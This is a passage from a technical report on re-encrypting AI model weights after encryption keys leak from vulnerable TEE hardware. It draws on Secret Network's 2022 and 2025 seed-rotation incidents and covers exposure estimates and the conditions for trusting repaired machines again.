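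The owner should also consider whether it still needs every checkpoint. A developer might keep 20 complete checkpoints for resuming training and reduce the other 480 to their weights alone. That leaves 280 TB of complete checkpoints and 960 TB of weights to write, or 1,240 TB in total. If the weights are already in separate files, the job also reads only 1,240 TB, and one stream finishes in under three days. Deleting a checkpoint that nobody will use again protects it better than re-encrypting it, and avoids the work of re-encryption.

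### The procedure

1. Choose a machine that the break does not affect. The job handles the plaintext weights along with both the old and the new keys, so running it on platform X would expose the new keys in the same way as the old ones. Platform Y is suitable, as are machines in the owner's own guarded building. The machine should be able to reach only the storage and the key service. For a large archive, the owner should give each worker only the keys for its own files, so that one compromised worker can't expose the rest.

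2. Stop all encryption under the old keys. A training run that saves a checkpoint every few hours will otherwise keep adding files that the stolen key can open.

3. Create a new random data key for each file and wrap it under a master key that was not exposed. The owner must not derive the new key from the old one, because a thief could then do the same calculation.

4. Decrypt the old file, compare its contents with the recorded hash, and write the newly encrypted version under a new name. If the owner has a copy of the same weights under a safe key, such as a version for platform Y, it should work from that one. It can then delete the exposed files immediately, without waiting for the job to finish.

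5. Read the new file back from storage and verify it. The verifying machine should obtain the data key by unwrapping the stored copy through the key service, not reuse the key that is still in the job's memory. This also tests the wrapped key. If the owner deleted the old file and then found that the new wrapped key was damaged, it would have lost the weights.

6. Switch the servers over. The broker starts releasing the new key, a few servers restart and load the new file, and the others follow if those servers work normally. AWS recommends a similar order for moving an encrypted disk to a new key, in which the customer attaches the new disk to a new virtual machine, brings that machine into service and only then removes the old one. When the last server has switched, the broker should refuse all requests for the old key.

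7. Destroy the old wrapped keys, including copies in file headers, configuration files and backups. The thief doesn't need them, but destroying them makes any forgotten old file unreadable to everybody else. The owner should first make sure that it has a verified backup under the new key.

8. Delete the old files everywhere, including earlier versions in the bucket, replicas, backups, disk snapshots, interrupted uploads and the local caches of servers. Files under Object Lock will outlast the job. The lock protects a backup from an intruder who wants to destroy it, but here it also preserves a file that the thief can decrypt. Until the lock expires, the owner can only restrict who reads the file.

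Google Cloud recommends testing rotation procedures before a real incident. For weights, re-encrypting a single checkpoint is a good test because it also gives the owner measured speeds to use in the formulas above. If the re-encryption job runs in a TEE, the owner needs to have the job's image approved in advance.

### Failures midway and mixed key versions

A job that processes hundreds of files for days will probably be interrupted at some point. If it writes each new file under a new name, a crash leaves the old file intact. The job can then discard the unfinished file and start it again with a fresh data key, which avoids any risk of repeating a nonce. Splitting the model into shards limits how much work has to be redone. With 62.5 GB shards and a speed of 5 GB/s, each stream loses at most 12.5 seconds of work per interruption.

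The owner also needs to record each file's status, such as "written", "verified", "in use" or "old copy deleted". Without this record, the owner may delete an old file before anyone has verified its replacement, or believe the job is complete while a replica still has the old version. NIST's draft says a recovery plan should cover an inventory of all keys and monitoring to confirm that every affected key has been replaced.

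Until re-encryption is finished, some files use old keys and others use new ones. Each file should carry the identifier of its data key so that a server can request the right one. A server that tries to decrypt an old file with a new key will get the same authentication error that a damaged file would cause. An operator who doesn't know about the key change might try to repair the file by restoring the old version from a backup. The error message should include the key identifiers to prevent this.

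For a sharded model, the owner should verify all 32 new shards before publishing a signed list of them, and servers should load only from that list. If servers instead pick up new shards one by one, the broker has to keep releasing the old key until the last shard is ready.

An attacker with write access to the storage could also put the old file back, or add a forged file encrypted under the old key. To stop attackers from restoring outdated data, Zhou and colleagues suggest including a counter in the encrypted data that rises with every critical update, and rejecting any backup whose counter is lower than the last one seen. This isn't enough after a key theft, because a thief with the old key can encrypt a file containing any counter value. The counter therefore needs to be in the signed list of shards, and the signing key should never be on the servers that load the model.

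### Whether updatable encryption would help

Updatable encryption lets a storage provider move a file from one key to another without seeing its contents. *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes*, by Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, describes how it works. The owner calculates a short "update token" from the old and new keys and sends it to the provider, which uses it to transform the encrypted file. The owner doesn't need to download the file, and no machine handles the plaintext.

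One method relies on a function *F* that produces masking values from a key and a position, and for which *F*(*k*₁, *i*) + *F*(*k*₂, *i*) = *F*(*k*₁ + *k*₂, *i*). In a simplified version:

1. The owner encrypts block *mᵢ* as *cᵢ* = *mᵢ* + *F*(*k*, *i*).
2. To change from key *k* to key *k′*, the owner sends the provider the token *Δ* = *k′* − *k*.
3. The provider calculates *cᵢ* + *F*(*Δ*, *i*), which equals *mᵢ* + *F*(*k′*, *i*), the same block encrypted under the new key.

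In this simplified version, anyone who has the old key and sees the token can add the two to get the new key. After a compromise, someone may well have the old key, so the owner has to protect the token as carefully as a key.

Boneh and colleagues built a version of this method that runs more than 200 times as fast as an earlier design based on elliptic curves. Their second scheme uses ordinary authenticated encryption and adds a new layer at each key change. It encrypts nearly as fast as AES, but the owner must fix the maximum number of key changes in advance, and decryption takes longer with every layer. In their tests, the layered scheme was the fastest for files re-encrypted up to about fifty times.

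An owner will rarely re-encrypt the same weights more than a few times, so the layered scheme suits model weights better. But it is a poor choice for a model in service, because it avoids one 7-minute job on a trusted machine but requires every server to remove an extra layer each time it loads the model. Restarting a fleet of 200 servers once would add 400 TB of decryption.

The provider also still has to read and rewrite the entire file, so updatable encryption doesn't reduce the storage system's work or the need for temporary space. Boneh and colleagues note that the provider must be trusted to discard the old file, just as with ordinary re-encryption.

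If the owner trusted no machine near the files, updatable encryption would let them re-encrypt the 7 PB archive without moving it out of the cloud. In the example, moving it costs $350,000 in fees and takes 65 days over a 10 Gbit/s link. But an owner who can rent unaffected TEEs in the same region also avoids the fees and the delay, and can keep using standard encryption.

Newer designs may improve the balance between security and speed. *PRGUE Schemes* (Andreeva and Weninger, 2025) notes that the most secure schemes so far depend on slow public-key methods, and proposes alternatives built from faster symmetric ones. Even a scheme as fast as AES would save little time on a 2 TB file, because sending the new version to the sites takes longer than encrypting it. The scheme would avoid that transfer only if each site's operator updated its own copy and deleted the old one, and the owner would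 rarely need protection from an operator it trusted to do that.

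## Judging whether keys released earlier can be trusted again

After an owner has updated or excluded the vulnerable machines and started replacing keys, somebody will ask whether the platform is trustworthy again. The owner has to decide three things separately:

- whether the machine can receive new keys
- whether the old data key can stay in use
- whether the weights that the old key protected are still secret

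A firmware update can make a machine fit to receive new keys, but it does not secure keys that an attacker has already copied or weights that the attacker has already decrypted.

Suppose an intruder read K1 from chip A17's memory in April but never obtained the encrypted weight file. After the update, A17 can receive new keys and the weights are still secret, but the owner has to stop using K1. Suppose instead the host switched on debug mode and copied the plaintext weights. A17 can still receive the keys to other models after the update, but this model's weights are no longer secret, and a new key would not protect them from that attacker.

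### Secret Network in 2022

Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes share one master key, had to make all three decisions in public. Each node keeps this 256-bit key, called the consensus seed, in an SGX enclave, which uses it to derive the keys for users' transactions and every application's stored data. A new node received the seed after passing attestation, then stored it on disk, encrypted so that only the enclave on the same processor could decrypt it. The seed had not changed since the network began.

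ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in certain Intel processors, became public on 9 August 2022. Van Schaik and colleagues report that the network's community thought it was unaffected, because the documentation required a server feature that none of the processors in the published attack supported. The researchers bought an HPE server with a Xeon E-2334 processor, registered it as an ordinary node, and adapted the attack to it. They recovered the AES key that encrypted the stored seed, which gave them the seed. The network also accepted non-server machines, contrary to the documentation.

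Attestation did not stop the researchers, because Intel's service still rated the vulnerable server as fully trusted. They used the seed to decrypt one of their own transactions on the live network. According to the project's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (SGX.Fail), they then signed a message with a key derived from the seed to prove they had held it, and destroyed their copies of the seed.

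On 4 October, a day after hearing from the researchers, SCRT Labs, which developed the network, revoked the credentials that new nodes needed for Intel's attestation service, so no more could join. On 2 November, an upgrade ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their copies of the seed, and machines with unaffected processors could join again. Intel's TCB recovery on 29 November made it possible to recognise patched machines, so they could return too.

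Replacing the seed took longer because the protocol had no easy way to change it. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* describes the first rotation, in version 1.7.1. The network left existing data under the original seed and used the new one only for data written afterwards. Nodes that joined later needed the original seed to read the old data, so the network sent them both seeds, even though researchers had already shown how to steal the original.

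Rotation could not make the earlier transactions private again. Anyone can download a blockchain's history, so a thief with the original seed can read it. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that nobody can ever give guarantees about transactions made under a leaked seed, and that users should assume everything on the existing chain was compromised.

### The precautionary rotation of 2025

In 2025, researchers used the WireTap attack to join Secret's test network. SCRT Labs took precautions, although there was no sign of theft on the live network. Secret Network announced that it had stopped admitting new nodes, limited the network to a list of known ones, and changed the seed in case someone else had found the technique earlier.

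Secret Network's *Testnet Upgraded to v1.21* describes the rotation as "lazy", meaning that the network used the new seed for new data and did not re-encrypt its history. Token holders approved version 1.21 in a vote that ended on 11 September (Secret Network, 2025), but the later announcement attributes the rotation to version 1.22, which also introduced the list of nodes. An attacker who can still join with a forged report after the rotation will receive the new seed too. For the same reason, an owner of weights should stop key release before creating replacement keys.

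A list of known nodes keeps out forged ones, but it doesn't stop the operator of a listed machine from extracting the master key. When TEE.fail became public in October, Secret Network told node operators they didn't need to do anything, since the measures against WireTap were already in place. But Chuang and colleagues had obtained the master key by reading a node's enclave, and a listed operator with the same equipment could do that too.

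In 2022, SCRT Labs had limited new nodes to server-class hardware as a precaution. This was poorly suited to the next attack, WireTap, which works on Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable server processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that SGX on consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because its memory encryption varied with every write.

### How far the comparison with weights holds

The case of PowerDVD, the Blu-ray player that kept accepting out-of-date machines, is closer to that of model weights because a film, like a model, doesn't change after release. Van Schaik and colleagues got the disc keys by writing a Python script that signed false reports with attestation keys from an unpatched Core i7 processor. The server run by PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, could not distinguish these reports from real ones, so it sent the keys to a program running outside SGX. The researchers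 then played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX support.

CyberLink was advised to divide its users into small groups with different keys. If a pirated film appeared, the company could trace the leak to a group and revoke that group's key before the next discs came out. This would protect future films, but anyone with the old keys could still decrypt the discs already on sale. Similarly, new keys can protect a developer's next model, but they can't stop someone who has already decrypted the current one from using it.

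Secret Network gained more from rotation than a model's owner would, because its new seed protects the new transactions people make every day, while a model's new data key protects the same weights as the old one. However, the encrypted weights are usually not public. A thief who has the data key still needs the encrypted file, so the weights can stay secret after a key theft that would have exposed Secret Network's transaction history, which anybody could download.

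Time also helps a model's owner more than it helps people whose payments were recorded, because payment records can remain sensitive for decades. SCRT Labs planned to end its support for Secret Network on 1 September 2026, according to the network's *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026), but anyone who holds the original seed and a copy of the chain can still read the old transactions.

A model loses commercial value as better ones appear. If a theft would cost $1 billion today and that figure halves every year, a theft in two years would cost $250 million. The harm from misuse may fall more slowly, since a model that can help with a cyberattack keeps that ability after its developer releases a better one.

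### Looking for evidence that nobody took the key

A key can be trusted again if the release log shows that it never reached an affected machine, as with K2 in the earlier example. For the other keys, the log shows only where someone could have stolen them.

Secret Network's nodes normally register on its blockchain, so the blockchain was its nearest equivalent to a log of key releases. Secret Network (2022) concluded from these registrations that the flaw affected fewer than 5% of nodes. About 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. SCRT Labs linked nearly all the other machines to known participants and said it was confident that no data had leaked.

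SGX.Fail disagrees and says there is "no way to know for certain". An operator could have used a healthy node's enclave to prepare a copy of the seed for a vulnerable machine without registering that machine on the blockchain. SCRT Labs considered such an attack possible in theory but implausible in this case. The vulnerable machine would still have needed a report from Intel's attestation service before 4 October, so Intel's records might have helped show whether the attack happened.

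The registrations make a theft less likely, but the researchers are right that they can't rule one out. Some machines remain unexplained, and knowing who owns a machine doesn't show what the owner did with it. With model weights, the model owner's log will be similarly incomplete if one server can pass a data key to another or a customer runs a second broker.

The owner also has to decide how long the key was exposed, and should count from its first release to an affected machine, not from the announcement of the flaw. SGX.Fail describes the 56 days from 9 August to 4 October as the most critical period, because anyone could then read about the flaw and still register a vulnerable machine. But the flaw's discoverers had told Intel about it 247 days before publication, and somebody else could have found it independently.

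It is just as hard to say when the exposure ended. An attacker who had saved the encrypted seed by 4 October could extract it from the same processor years later, without contacting the network again. A data key stays exposed for as long as anyone has a vulnerable machine with a stored copy of it, or a paused virtual machine that holds it.

If custody records show that nobody has been alone with a server since the owner installed it, an interposer is unlikely, but an attack through the host's software is still possible.

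Network and storage records are better evidence of whether the weights were stolen than of whether the key was, since 2 TB is far harder to move unnoticed than 32 bytes. If the encrypted file was only stored in the owner's storage bucket, and the access log shows no unexplained downloads, a thief who has the key probably has no file to decrypt. The owner still needs to check that nobody copied the plaintext weights from a server. On a customer's premises, these records are much weaker evidence, because the customer controls the network and can carry a disk out of the building.

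None of these records directly shows whether somebody read a TEE's memory. Reading memory does not alter it, and the software inside the TEE usually can't detect the read. A hostile operator also controls the host's logs. In the attack on Secret Network, for example, the extraction took place on the attacker's own computer.

A short calculation shows how much an absence of traces is worth. Let *p* be the owner's estimate of the chance of a theft before it looks for traces, and *d* the chance that a theft would have left a trace. If the owner finds nothing, the chance of a theft falls to:

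*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

If *p* is 10%, *d* might be only 5% for a software attack by a hostile host, and finding nothing lowers the estimate to 9.5%. For an interposer in a guarded room with cameras, *d* might be 90%, and finding nothing lowers the estimate to 1.1%. An investigation that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if the attack would probably have left evidence.

### Estimating the exposure

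Suppose the log shows that *n* affected machines held a data key for *m* months. If *r* is the chance that somebody takes the key from a given machine in a given month, and each machine and month is independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* × *m*)

For 40 machines, this gives:

| Assumed chance per machine per month | Exposed for 3 months | Exposed for 12 months |
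|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 38% |
| 1% | 70% | 99% |

The owner can get the number of machines and months from its records, but has to guess *r*. Nobody has good data on it, because successful thefts of this kind can go unnoticed. Over three months, the result ranges from about 1% to 70%, depending only on the guess.

The assumption of independence matters as much. If 40 unrelated operators run one machine each, and each operator has a 2% chance of being a thief, the chance of at least one theft is 55%. If a single operator with the same 2% chance runs all the machines, the chance is 2%, whether there are 40 machines or 400. The formula therefore works better for unrelated intruders than for a hostile operator, because one operator's decision to steal applies to every machine it runs.

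Because *P* is so uncertain, the owner should first work out how high it must be to justify re-encryption. At the prices used earlier, re-encrypting a 2 TB file costs about $140, which covers a month's storage of a second copy and the transfer out of the cloud. Suppose a theft of the weights would cost $1 billion, and there is a one in ten chance that a thief who has the key does not yet have the file, in which case re-encryption would stop them. Re-encryption is then worthwhile if *P* is above 0.00014%. Every result in the table is thousands of times higher, so the owner can re-encrypt without refining the estimate.

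A second copy of the 7 PB checkpoint archive costs $140,000 for a month. If the theft of these older checkpoints would cost $100 million, with the same one in ten chance, the threshold is 1.4%. The table has results above and below that threshold, so in this case the decision does depend on the guess.

### The strict and the risk-based positions

The strict position is to treat every key released to an affected machine as lost. The best argument for it is that a theft can go undetected and keys are usually easy to replace, so the owner gains little by trying to prove that a key is safe. Such proofs can also rest on false assumptions. In 2022, Secret Network's community believed that its hardware requirements kept vulnerable machines out, but a vulnerable server bought to test those requirements passed attestation.

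An owner can apply the strict rule to the key without also writing off the weights. The owner replaces the key, restricts access to the file encrypted under the old one, and keeps protecting the weights as if they were secret, which takes little effort even if they are not. If a thief may have the file, applying the rule consistently would mean treating the weights as lost along with the key. But the owner would then have to write off every model on SEV-SNP several times a year, and might stop guarding weights that nobody had taken.

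Under a risk-based approach, an operator keeps a key if the attack needed access that nobody had. Flashbots applied this reasoning to WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, saying that the attacks fell within the existing threat model of its product BuilderNet and required no changes. Secret Network applied it to the AI and virtual machine services it runs in certified data centres, where it called physical access "effectively impossible".

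Replacing keys carries its own risks, which is a good argument for keeping the old ones if the attack could not have happened. Every re-encryption job handles the plaintext weights on another machine, and a mistake can cause an outage or destroy the only usable copy.

But "nobody had access" usually means that nobody had the access that the published attack requires. For example, extracting the root secret of AMD's Milan chips required physical tampering before BadFuse, so an owner could reasonably have kept keys on servers that nobody had touched. Shen and Qin point out that attackers can also carry out some memory attacks through software. The owner could not have known in 2021 whether somebody already had such a method.

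The strict position is therefore better for a model in service, because the owner can replace the key in less than an hour without having to settle who could have reached which machine. The risk-based position is reasonable for a large archive if the owner itself controlled the building, has custody records from the day of installation, and knows of no way to get the same secret through software.

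### Restoring key release under new keys

After WireTap, one blockchain project kept its SGX machines, while Phala, the blockchain network behind dstack, retired them and moved to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. This removed the machines that WireTap had broken, but TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from TDX machines too.

Secret Network kept SGX and set conditions for new machines. Its *Upcoming Network Upgrades* announced that the network would ban older, end-of-life Xeon E processors and that the community would vote on each new machine's identifier, except for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which could join without a vote. According to *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25*, version 1.25 added support for machines checked by Proof of Cloud.

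An owner of weights can set similar conditions, and should resume key release to a repaired machine only if it meets all of these:

1. **A fresh report shows the fix.** Secret Network's seed service sends each node a random challenge and releases the seed only after receiving a new report that contains it. A node can't reuse a report from before the repair. If the attestation key may have leaked, the machine also needs a new one, and the broker has to refuse the old one.

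2. **The chip has no exposed secret that the update leaves in place.** A Milan processor on somebody else's premises fails this test, whatever firmware it reports.

3. **The machine starts clean.** The operator installs firmware from a trusted source, restarts the server, and deletes stored copies of old keys, snapshots and paused virtual machines.

4. **The owner trusts whoever could still attack it.** If the vendor has no fix for memory-bus attacks, the chip should be on the owner's list and in a building where the owner trusts the staff.

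5. **The broker releases only new keys.** The owner should re-encrypt every file that the machine needs before readmitting it. Otherwise, the machine will have to request old keys, as Secret Network's new nodes did.

6. **A named person has approved the decision.** The record should include the evidence and say what would reverse the decision, such as published exploit code or a second flaw in the same component.

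Starting with a less valuable model is sensible because it limits the loss if the owner has misjudged the machine. But a month without incidents is poor evidence that the machine is safe, because an undetected theft would have looked the same.

Suppose the flaw on platform X in the earlier example exposed memory but no lasting secret. Chip A31 never ran the vulnerable firmware, so it can receive the replacement for K1 immediately. A17 already reports version 24 and can receive new keys after a clean restart. A52 last reported version 22 and gets no new keys until its operator updates it. The owner retires K1 and K4. K3 reached A17 only after the update, so the owner can keep it if the stored attestation report shows that the virtual machine had also started on version 24. Otherwise, the owner should replace K3 too.
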